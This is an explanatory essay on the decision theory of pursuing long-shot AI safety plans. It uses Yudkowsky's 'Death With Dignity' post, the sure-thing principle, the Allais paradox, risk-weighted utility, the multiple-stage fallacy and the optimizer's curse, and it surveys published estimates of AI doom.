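# Acting on long-shot plans: decision theory and the expected value of safety work that will probably fail

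## What is the argument for acting as if a long-shot plan will work?

A long-shot plan is one that its supporters or well-informed critics think has at most a few per cent chance of success. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers rules for when such a plan deserves effort and money. These rules matter in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Some people in the field think that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, which they call doom. Some of them also think that any given plan for preventing it will probably fail, but they still have to decide what to do.

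Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, has an imaginary questioner argue for acting as if a long-shot plan will work in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. The questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and knows of arguments that it is almost certainly doomed. He proposes to act as if he believed in it anyway, because if those arguments are right "we're all dead anyways". When Yudkowsky says no, the questioner restates his case in more technical language, suggesting that all of humanity's expected utility lies in the possible worlds where his scheme turns out to be feasible. Yudkowsky rejects that too, mainly because he thinks that worlds in which humanity survives do not look like that.

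### The post and its author

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for its long-running research on getting powerful AI systems to do what their developers want. He was one of the first to take seriously the idea of machines far more capable than people. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of his latest book, Ball (2025) still credits him with helping to introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder.

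The post's date makes it look like a joke, and Yudkowsky plays along. When his last questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's prank, he says that of course it is, then adds that it is really a preview of what he might need to say later. A MIRI staff member clarified this in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, both endorsed. According to the comment, only the title and the answer about April Fool's are jokes, and the rest is Yudkowsky's honest view, loosely worded in places (he writes "0%" where he means a very small number). The title is a joke because neither a high probability of doom nor a frame of mind for coping with it is a strategy. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share his pessimism. The commenter had surveyed them about a year earlier, and the five who replied answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and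 98% to a question about the risk. The commenter noted that the sample was tiny, but the answers do contradict the idea that everyone at MIRI gave humanity less than a 5% chance.

Yudkowsky had raised this theme before the April post. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he said that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that the best way to prepare for an unforeseen stroke of luck was probably to try to "die with more dignity". He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so the phrase does not mean giving up. In December 2025, more than three years after the post, Lawfare described his pessimism as stable.

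### The argument in steps

Call one possible way that things could be or turn out a world. The questioner's reasoning then needs rather more premises than he states:

1. Either the scheme can work or it cannot.
2. If it cannot work, everyone dies, whatever the scheme-holder does.
3. If it can work, it will save everyone, provided that he pursues it wholeheartedly.
4. Where every available act leads to the same outcome, that outcome is no reason to prefer one act to another.
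5. So only the worlds in which the scheme can work bear on his choice (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. In those worlds, pursuing the scheme wholeheartedly is the best thing he can do (from 3).
7. So he should act as if the scheme will work.

This list does not include the probability of success. A critic can argue the scheme's chances down from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, and its supporter can agree each time and carry on as before. That immunity to criticism makes the argument attractive to him, but it is also a reason to be suspicious of it.

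Premise 1 is a truism and premise 4 sounds like common sense. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Accepting it means accepting that no other plan would save anyone, so the planner's time and money have no better use. It also means accepting that what he does in the doomed worlds affects nothing else of value, including the years people have left before the end and any colleagues' plans he might obstruct. The last step is also questionable, because the premises compare acts, while "act as if it will work" sounds like advice about belief as well.

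### Missing the last train

An ordinary choice involves all the concepts needed to test the argument. A traveller is still a few minutes from the station when the last train home is due to leave. If she misses it, she will pay $40 for a taxi. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the train is on time, in which case she will miss it even if she runs. There is a 10% chance that it is slightly late and she will catch it only if she runs, and a 10% chance that it is so late that she will catch it even if she walks. She would pay $3 to avoid running.

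The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If catching the train saves her a $40 taxi fare, walking has an expected value of 0.1 × $40 = $4, and running has an expected value of 0.2 × $40 − $3 = $5. She should run, even though she will probably miss the train and take a taxi anyway.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose a commuter has a 20% chance of catching her train given that she runs, and a 10% chance given that she walks. Given that she runs and the train is late, her chance is 100%. That figure is correct, but she can't plan her evening around it because she doesn't know whether the train is late.

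*Marginal value* is the difference that one more unit of effort or money makes. Running costs her $3 and raises her chance of catching the train by ten percentage points, which is worth $4. The very late train accounts for half of her chance of getting home cheaply, but it gives her no reason to run, since she would catch it anyway.

To put the scheme-holder's argument in the same notation, let *s* be the probability that his scheme can work and *V* the value of humanity's survival, with doom counted as zero. Given premises 2 and 3, pursuing the scheme has an expected value of *sV* and doing anything else has an expected value of zero, so the scheme is the better choice for any *s* above zero. But if some other use of the same effort would save humanity with probability *r*, its expected value is *rV*, and the scheme is better only if *s* is larger than *r*. A scheme with a 1% chance is worse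 than an alternative with a 2% chance. The size of *s* drops out of the argument only because premise 2 implicitly sets *r* to zero.

This also helps with the questioner's second attempt. If doom counts as zero, all expected value lies in worlds where humanity survives, but that follows from the scoring and is equally true of every plan. He needs premise 2 again to get from "worlds where humanity survives" to "worlds where my scheme works."

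### Three meanings of "act as if"

The advice to act as if a plan will work can mean at least three things, and the traveller can show how they differ.

If she *believes* that the train will be slightly late, she runs, but she also texts her family that she will be home by midnight and turns down the last free taxi outside the station. A belief affects every decision that depends on it, including ones unrelated to running.

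She might instead *choose as if* the train will be slightly late, while still thinking it probably won't be. She keeps her probabilities at 80%, 10% and 10%, but picks the act that would be best if the slight delay were certain.

Or she might *choose by the worlds in which her choice matters*. Running and walking lead to different results only if the train is slightly late, so she looks for the benefit of running in that case. But she still multiplies that benefit by 10% and counts the downside of running in every world, because she will be out of breath in all of them.

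When running costs $3, she should run under all three approaches. Suppose she can run fast enough only if she abandons a $25 bag of shopping, which raises the cost to $28. If she believes in the slight delay, or chooses as if it were certain, she drops the bag, since $40 is more than $28. If she chooses by the worlds in which her choice matters, she compares $28 with $4 and keeps her shopping.

People with a scheme for preventing doom split the same way. Someone who believes in the scheme stops looking for its flaws and tells donors that it will work. Someone who merely chooses as if it will work may give donors an honest forecast, but still spends the whole budget on it. Someone who chooses by the worlds in which the choice matters puts the money wherever it is likely to make the most difference, which may or may not be the scheme. The questioner in Yudkowsky's post asks whether he should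 act as if he *believes* the scheme will work, which combines the first two approaches, though none of his premises are about belief.

### Who faces the question

How plausible premise 2 is depends on how likely one thinks doom is, a probability that people in the field call p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

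Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is near the bottom of the range. He gives no number, but Scribner reports that he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

Many estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe fall between about 10% and 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median answer for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk around 20%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works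 on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts that his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned the same week in protest at the AI race.

Others think humanity probably won't survive AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now writes scenarios of AI development, put the chance of extinction or something close to it at 70% in July 2026, according to the blogger gcoleman86 in *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy Percent*. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. The newspaper published the profile in September 2025, and Currier (2025) reproduces its opening. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given an estimate as high as 99.99%.

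*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Soares put the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. In October 2026 he said it was more than 50% likely that humanity does not have another decade, and Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, quotes him as adding "I don't think it's inevitable". The two figures are probably consistent, because only the first assumes that current trends continue. If the chance of the world staying on its current course were 55%, for example, 95% of that would be about 52%. Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems, so he evidently sees a way to survive that does not depend on a clever technical scheme. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, then, premise 2 needs its own argument.

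It is plainly false for someone who thinks doom is 10% likely, because they see a 90% chance of survival without the scheme, and a reckless scheme could lower that chance. They can still face a long shot, though, since a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing doom is a long shot whether its backers think doom is 10% or 99% likely.

None of these figures is very reliable, even to the nearest ten percentage points. Hinton says that anyone who offers one is "just making a wild guess", and Harford observes that the usual way to check a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, doesn't work well for a forecast that everyone will die. Yudkowsky dislikes people swapping such estimates. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests that they instead ask each other what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction.

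### The questions inside the argument

Someone who argues for acting as if his long-shot plan will work is combining several questions that could have different answers. The most formal is whether a person may ignore the worlds that no available act can change, and what exactly must be true of those worlds first. Another, largely factual, question is whether *his* plan succeeds in the remaining worlds, since humanity might survive for some reason that nobody planned. A third is how the forecast itself affects the value of safety work. A higher p(doom) could make a year of that work more or less valuable, and could change which work is worth doing, including work that helps only after the main plan has failed.

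Someone who settles all of that still has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone should count at its full expected value. It is unclear whether "we're all dead anyways" would excuse lying to donors or breaking the law. There is also the psychological question of whether anyone can work hard for years on a plan they expect to fail, and this question may be what first draws many people to the argument.

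## When may the worlds where nothing helps be left out of the decision?

The scheme-holder's fourth premise was that an outcome shared by every available act is no reason to choose between them. The statistician Leonard Savage built much of modern decision theory on a very similar rule. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) introduces it with a businessman deciding whether to buy a piece of property. He thinks the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Savage called this rule the *sure-thing principle* and thought that hardly any other principle of decision outside logic is so readily accepted.

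The businessman prefers the same act in both cases, whereas in a doomed world neither act is better. Savage's postulate P2, his formal version of the principle, covers this situation. Suppose two acts have the same outcome as each other in every world outside some group B. Under P2, a person's preference between the acts must not depend on what that shared outcome is. For the scheme-holder, B is the group of worlds in which his choice makes a difference, and the shared outcome everywhere else is doom. His choice should stay the same even if the outcome in those other worlds were a golden age.

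### Why the doomed worlds cancel

Anyone who already accepts expected value gets P2 for free, because it follows from the arithmetic. Let *f* and *g* be two acts, *p(w)* the probability of world *w*, and *u(f, w)* the value of the outcome that *f* has in that world. Then:

EV(*f*) − EV(*g*) = sum over all worlds of *p(w)* × [*u(f, w)* − *u(g, w)*]

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Lara Buchak credits this world-by-world comparison to Mark Colyvan, who proposed it for certain gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. For a finite number of worlds, it gives the same results as ordinary expected value.

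In every world where both acts end the same way, the bracket is zero, so the whole term is zero however large *p(w)* is. So only the other worlds determine whether the difference is positive or negative.

The probability of the doomed worlds still matters indirectly, because the higher it is, the less probability is left for the worlds where the choice makes a difference. If the doomed worlds have a probability of 95%, the expected difference between the two acts is a twentieth of what it would be if those worlds were impossible. So the planner may ignore them when deciding which act is better, but not when working out how much better it is. The size of the difference matters when one of the acts requires giving something up, as it did for the traveller who had to decide whether a 10% chance of a late train was worth giving up her shopping for.

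Savage calls an event *null* if a person considers it virtually impossible, and what happens in a null event is irrelevant to every decision. The doomed worlds are not null. They are irrelevant to a choice between two acts that do equally well in them, but may be highly relevant to the next choice, such as whether to save for a pension. Someone who starts to *believe* that his scheme will work is in effect treating the doomed worlds as null, and the sure-thing principle does not justify that.

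### Sunk probability and sunk cost

A sunk cost is money that is gone whatever one does next. If someone has paid $60 for a concert ticket that she can't return or resell, she is $60 poorer whether she goes or stays at home, so the $60 cancels when she compares the two evenings. By analogy, the total probability of the worlds whose outcome no available act can change might be called *sunk probability*, though there is no established term for it. It cancels too, because those worlds turn out the same whichever act one chooses.

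The analogy is imperfect. The concertgoer knows what he paid, while sunk probability is someone's estimate of how much is beyond help. Sunk probability also depends on which acts the planner is considering, whereas the ticket price can't be recovered by thinking of a new option. If the planner thinks of a new act that would save humanity in some of the worlds he had written off, those worlds are no longer sunk.

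Sunk probability is not the same as p(doom) either, which also includes worlds where humanity dies because people made the wrong choice. Someone might put p(doom) at 98% and think half of that is avoidable. Soares's conditional figure of at least 95%, for instance, is not an estimate of how much is already lost.

### Three ways for the cancellation to fail

**The acts may not really tie.** Savage gives a good example of why outcomes need careful description. A person who can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit is about to go on a picnic, and doesn't know whether there will be water nearby. The outcomes that matter to him are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a racket while his friends swim, rather than simply owning a racket or a suit. "Everyone dies" is too coarse in the same way, because it leaves out when and how people die, and what their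 lives were like until then.

Suppose a scheme adds half a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival but brings the end forward by a year in the 95% of worlds that are lost anyway. The lost year is then 190 times as likely as the gain (0.95 divided by 0.005), so the scheme is worth pursuing only if survival is worth more than 190 such years. Many people would say it easily is, but they still have to make the comparison, because acting and not acting no longer lead to equally good outcomes in the lost worlds. Some safety work is meant to do good in worlds where the main plan has failed, so anyone evaluating it has to include those worlds too.

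**The act may change which world comes about.** In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Pearl (2016) retells a counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the chances of a candidate who would be a disaster for the city. Buying is a good deal once the election is over, whoever has won, but it may be a terrible one beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city is worth 100 to him under the good candidate and nothing under the bad one, and that owning the property adds 5 either way. If buying cuts the good candidate's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, the expected value is 45 for buying and 60 for not buying.

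Jeffrey repaired the principle by restricting it to cases in which the state of the world is independent of the act. Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, considers this stricter than necessary. His version requires only that the event be equally probable whichever act the person *does*, so a correlation between act and event doesn't matter unless the act affects the event's probability. For example, pessimists may be more inclined to adopt desperate schemes, but that doesn't mean that adopting one makes the world more dangerous. A scheme to build a more powerful AI system sooner might well make it more dangerous. If the scheme would raise the share of lost worlds from 95% to 97%, the calculation should include the extra two percentage points.

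Sorting worlds by how they end violates this condition. A student might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that revision is unnecessary if she passes and useless if she fails, and that she may as well go to the beach. She overlooks the fact that revising affects whether she passes. Dividing worlds into those where we survive and those where we don't makes the same mistake. The planner has to divide them by facts that his choice doesn't affect, such as how hard the technical problem is.

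**Other plans may work where the scheme cannot.** Here the scheme-holder's argument usually goes wrong, and an example with invented numbers shows how.

### A scheme against general preparation

Suppose a planner must put all his effort into either the scheme or general preparation, meaning work that could help with whatever opportunity arises. He sorts the possible worlds into three kinds.

| Kind of world | Probability | Survival if he bets everything on the scheme | Survival with general preparation |
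|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme's assumption holds | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Some other opening appears | 4% | 0% | 25% |
| Lost whatever anyone does | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| All worlds together | 100% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The scheme gains 0.4 percentage points in the worlds that suit it (1% × 40 points) and loses 1 point in the worlds with some other opening (4% × 25 points). The 95% of worlds where nothing helps don't affect either figure. Overall, the scheme is 0.6 points worse.

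If the planner drops the 95% chance that nothing helps and rescales the rest, the two remaining kinds of world have probabilities of 20% and 80%. The scheme then succeeds 10% of the time and general preparation 22%, so preparation is 2.2 times as good as the scheme, as before. But if he also drops the 4%, only the worlds where the scheme's assumption holds remain. In those worlds the scheme succeeds 50% of the time and preparation only 10%, so the scheme looks five times as good and he wrongly chooses it.

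"If my scheme can't work, we're all dead anyways" leaves out both the 95% of worlds where nothing helps and the 4% where only preparation can. In the 4%, the statement is true only of someone who has already bet everything on the scheme. Pearl discusses a similar statistical illusion. When doctors get better at detecting an illness, some people move from the healthy group to the ill group, and average lifespan appears to rise in both groups although no treatment has improved. The planner can fool himself in the same way if he judges each act only by the worlds where success is still possible after he chooses it. If he bets on the scheme, success is possible in 1% of worlds and happens in half of those. If he prepares, it is possible in 5% and happens in 22% of those. The scheme has the higher rate only because betting on it rules out success in the 4%, so those worlds are not counted against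 it.

The ranking depends on his estimate of the other openings. If their total probability is below 1.6%, with the other numbers unchanged, the scheme becomes the better bet. Someone who was sure there were no other openings would accept premise 2 and would be right to bet everything on the scheme. The sure-thing principle supports his argument up to that point, and the remaining disagreement is about what the world is like.

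### The Allais paradox

Not everyone accepts the sure-thing principle, and some people reject it after thinking hard about it. The French economist Maurice Allais confronted Savage over it at a colloquium in Paris in 1952, an encounter that *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) revisits. Savage's book presents Allais's example as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

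| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune for a larger one. Many of them also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is five times as large. But on the first eleven tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2. The two choices differ only in the prizes on tickets 12 to 100, where both gambles in each pair pay the same amount.

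No set of utilities fits both preferences. If *u* is the utility of a prize, the first preference implies that 0.11 × *u*($500,000) is greater than 0.1 × *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 × *u*(nothing), and the second implies that it is smaller.

Tickets 12 to 100 stand for the worlds that nobody's choice can affect. Whatever one chooses, they are safe in the first pair and lost in the second. A person with Allais's preferences plays safe in the first pair and gambles in the second, so she can't cross out those tickets before deciding. I don't think this is silly, because she has a guarantee to lose only in the first pair.

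Savage himself at first preferred Gambles 1 and 4. He then arranged the prizes by ticket, as in the table, and reasoned that his choice would not matter if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up. That left the first eleven tickets, where he preferred the $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He felt that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because $2,228.41 seems only slightly more. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. The comparison will mainly persuade people who share Savage's reaction to the table. Savage accepted that anyone who keeps both of Allais's preferences after careful thought has to abandon or modify the principle.

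### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Buchak has developed a theory on which Allais's preferences are rational. In ordinary expected value, an improvement counts in proportion to its probability. Buchak allows a person to give less than proportional weight to benefits that she would get only in the luckier worlds. To value an act, one lists its outcomes from worst to best, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and calculates:

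*u*(*x*₁) + sum from *i* = 2 to *n* of *r*(probability of getting *x*ᵢ or better) × [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)]

She starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. This *risk function* runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never decreases. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is cautious and gives a one-in-ten chance of a benefit a weight of only one in a hundred.

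Suppose someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to $500,000 and 2 to $2,500,000. Gamble 1 is worth 1 to her. Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or about 0.990, so she prefers Gamble 1. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11², or about 0.012, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so she prefers Gamble 4. These are Allais's preferences. Someone with the same utilities who maximises expected utility picks Gambles 2 and 4.

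### Defences of the principle

One can defend the sure-thing principle by redescribing the outcomes. A person who draws ticket 1 after choosing Gamble 2 gets nothing and also regrets having turned down a certain fortune. With Gamble 4 she gets nothing but has less to regret. If those are different outcomes, the table is wrong and Allais's preferences don't conflict with the principle. But someone who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any behaviour fit the principle. Savage recognised this danger when defending utility theory, and thought no fixed rule could settle when such reinterpretation goes too far.

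A more interesting defence looks at what happens when decisions come in stages. Suppose that the cautious person above has chosen Gamble 1, and before the draw someone tells her that her ticket is one of the first eleven and offers her a chance to switch to Gamble 2. Keeping the $500,000 is worth 1 to her. Switching gives her ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. So she switches, although she preferred Gamble 1 when she made her plan. If she sees this coming, she knows that hearing about her ticket will in effect give her Gamble 2, and she would pay a small amount not to hear. Savage regarded it as obvious that free information is never a disadvantage, since one can always ignore it. (He made an allowance for news that is painful in itself, such as a fatal diagnosis.)

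She could avoid this by sticking to her plan. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a risk such a person has borne may still affect what she wants next, even if it did not materialise. She then behaves consistently over time, but she lets possibilities that are now closed influence her choice.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think this drawback is too serious to accept. They criticize a different family of theories, which drop the sure-thing principle to allow for a dislike of unknown probabilities. Their example uses an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Some people prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer betting on red or yellow to betting on black or yellow. Suppose such a person can pay in advance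 for a prize on yellow, then learns that the ball is not yellow, and must choose between black and red. To stay true to his original preferences, he must choose red if he paid and black if he didn't. So if he refuses to ignore sunk probability, he can end up letting a sunk cost decide his bet, since he can't recover the payment and can no longer win the yellow prize.

None of this proves that Allais's preferences are irrational. Someone who cares a great deal about guarantees might accept the occasional change of plan, or pay not to know something, but she should know that these are among the drawbacks of her view.

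### If survival and doom are the only outcomes

Much of this dispute does not affect the choice between the scheme and general preparation. The two sides mostly agree on a weaker rule, *stochastic dominance*. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to do that well or better, and for some level it is more likely. Nearly everyone thinks one should not choose a dominated act.

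With only two outcomes there are only two levels to check. Both acts are certain to lead to doom or better. The probability of "survival or better" is simply the chance of survival, so the act with the higher chance of survival dominates. Every rule that respects stochastic dominance must therefore rank acts by their chance of survival, whatever its attitude to risk. If survival is worth 1 and doom 0, Buchak's formula reduces to *r*(*p*). For the cautious person, preparation is worth 0.011² = 0.000121 and the scheme 0.005² = 0.000025. She prefers preparation, like everyone else. (This assumes that *r* always rises. If it were flat near zero, as it is for someone who treats tiny probabilities as if they were zero, the two acts could come out equal.)

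People don't always follow this rule. In two experiments with a three-coloured roulette wheel, *Why choose wisely if you have already paid* found that participants with sunk costs chose a dominated option significantly more often than those without. The colours were not equally likely, so these participants were accepting a smaller chance of the same prize. In the second experiment, participants made this mistake more often when the expected value was low. Betting on a roulette wheel is very different from deciding whether to continue a failing research programme after ten years, but the finding gives some reason to worry that sunk costs could distort that decision too.

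Attitude to risk becomes important when the acts require sacrifices. Suppose that doing nothing means certain doom and that general preparation, with its 1.1% chance of success, requires the same sacrifice in every world. The sacrifice breaks the tie between the acts in the doomed worlds, so those worlds must be included in the calculation again. Someone who maximises expected value should give up at most 0.011 of the value of survival to prepare. The cautious person should give up at most 0.011², or 0.000121, which is about a ninetieth as much. If humanity's chance of survival were already 90% and preparation raised it to 91.1%, she should give up at most 0.911² − 0.9², or about 0.02. That is around 165 times as much for the same improvement of 1.1 percentage points.

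A third outcome can even reverse the ranking. Suppose humanity might survive but permanently lose control of its future, and the planner values this outcome at 0.3. A project with a 3% chance of that outcome and a 97% chance of doom has an expected value of 0.009, less than the 0.011 for general preparation. But the cautious person values the project at 0.03² × 0.3 = 0.00027, more than twice the value she gives preparation. The two rules can rank the acts differently because neither act dominates the other.

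The dominance argument also depends on each act having a definite chance of success. Suppose the planner is confident about the 1% for his scheme's assumption but thinks the probability of some other opening could be anything from 0% to 8%. General preparation then has between a 0.1% and a 2.1% chance of success, against 0.5% for the scheme. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each act by its lowest expected value across the probabilities that the person takes seriously. The scheme does better by that rule, because its worst case is 0.5% and general preparation's is 0.1%. But this result depends on the planner treating the 1% as known and the 4% as a guess, and he will rarely have grounds for being so much surer of his own scheme's assumption. If the 1% might also be zero, both acts have a worst case of zero and the rule ranks them equally.

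## What goes wrong when people assume that their own scheme will work?

The comparison between the scheme and general preparation used invented probabilities. Real planners have to estimate their own, often for schemes they thought of themselves, and Yudkowsky expects them to do it badly. His main objection is that survival is more likely to come through an opening nobody foresaw. He also has practical objections: people make one convenient assumption after another, they overrate their schemes, and the schemes take resources from better work or do damage.

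### Stacked assumptions

Yudkowsky says that people who assume away one unpleasant fact usually go on to assume away others, each time telling themselves that they are doomed if the fact is true. He writes that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever".

Suppose a scheme is certain to work if five independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 30% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The planner may never calculate this, because he makes the assumptions one at a time, perhaps months apart, and a 30% chance seems worth taking each time. In the earlier example, general preparation had a 1.1% chance of success. The scheme's chance is still higher than that after three assumptions (2.7%), but it is lower after the fourth (0.81%).

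"Exactly one" is too strict as decision theory. If doom is certain unless A holds, and also certain unless B holds, then only worlds with both A and B affect the choice, and the planner may bet on both. But he needs a new version of premise 2 for each assumption, so by the fifth he has claimed five times that nothing else could save anyone. He also has to compare the alternatives with the joint probability of all his assumptions, rather than with the latest 30%. Yudkowsky says that people usually don't keep count, and a limit of one is a sensible rule for those who don't.

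Multiplying can also make a probability look far too small. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, explains that Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, treats the forecast as a clear case of a mistake he had long warned against, that of listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a tiny one.

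Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes a diagnosis of Silver's forecast about Trump. The probability for each stage should be conditional on having passed the earlier ones, but Silver was probably picturing Trump as he looked in 2015, not a Trump who had already won several rounds. Even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. They also forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's figures would have given Trump only a 25% chance after he had passed four stages, though it allows that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable.

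The same correction can sometimes raise the estimated chance that a set of stacked assumptions all hold. Suppose all five depend largely on whether AI companies are willing to cooperate. The first has a 30% chance, and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or about 12%, roughly fifty times higher than 0.24%. Small errors in the estimate for each stage matter too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains. Ten stages with a 90% chance each have a 35% chance of all succeeding, but someone who guesses 75% for each will get 6%.

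A critic who lists many obstacles risks making this mistake. Someone with their own scheme is more likely to make the one van Gelder discusses, which is failing to multiply the probabilities at all.

### A scheme that passes review

Yudkowsky next objects that the planner's estimate is too high to begin with. He says that in a complicated, untested field, a scheme that at first seems 40% likely to work has close to a 0% chance in real life. If a scheme for making advanced AI safe looked certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance. He compares the problem to designing rockets or securing computers, but worse, because extreme forces and hostile pressures break things that nobody could fully test beforehand.

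Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how likely a scheme is to work once it has passed a review. Suppose that one scheme in 100 is workable, and that an expert review passes 90% of workable schemes and 10% of unworkable ones. Out of 1,000 schemes, 10 are workable, and 9 of those pass. Of the 990 unworkable schemes, 99 also pass. So 108 schemes pass, and only 9 of them, about 8%, are workable. An inventor who knows that the reviewers are right nine times out of ten will naturally expect a scheme that passes to have closer to a 90% chance of working.

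Yudkowsky is right about the direction, then, but 8% is a long way from 0%. To bring the figure down to 0.1% with the same review, workable schemes would have to be as rare as one in 9,000. Bad reviewers can't explain the difference, because even if they passed workable and unworkable schemes at the same rate, the chance would still be 1%. His claim therefore needs an extremely low *prior*, the probability assigned before seeing the evidence.

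Another defence of Yudkowsky's figure is that a workable scheme would usually look much better than 40% likely to succeed. A security engineer who thinks her system has a 40% chance of withstanding attack probably already suspects a hole. Suppose that a careful judge would give a verdict of 40% to only 2% of workable schemes, because most of the others look nearly certain, but to 20% of unworkable ones. That verdict then divides the odds that a scheme will work by ten, from 1:99 to 1:990, which leaves a chance of about 0.1%. I think this is the better defence, and it fits his 50% for a scheme that seems certain. It would be wrong for a field where good ideas usually look doubtful at first, and AI safety might be such a field. It also doesn't apply to someone whose 40% already accounts for how often such schemes fail, since he would be applying the same discount twice.

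A second review can change the odds substantially if it is as reliable as the first and its errors are independent. One in six of the schemes that passed the first review will pass again, and those have a 45% chance of working. The chance for the other five in six falls back to 1%. If the first reviewers trained the second and they share the same blind spots, a second pass barely raises the chance above 8%.

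### The optimizer's curse

People can overrate their schemes even when their estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average. Suppose three projects are each worth zero, and someone estimates their values with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so he picks that project expecting 0.85 and gets nothing. The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless projects, the highest estimate will be about two standard deviations above zero, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

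The curse weakens as the projects' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant spotted an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the person picks the best project 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

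The optimizer's curse can affect people who never make explicit calculations. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares several charities by how he feels about them. His impressions are uncertain, and he funds the charity that seems best, so the curse applies to him too. Someone with a clever plan for saving the world has probably chosen it in a similar way, by thinking of a dozen ideas, dropping the ones that looked hopeless, and growing attached to the one that was left.

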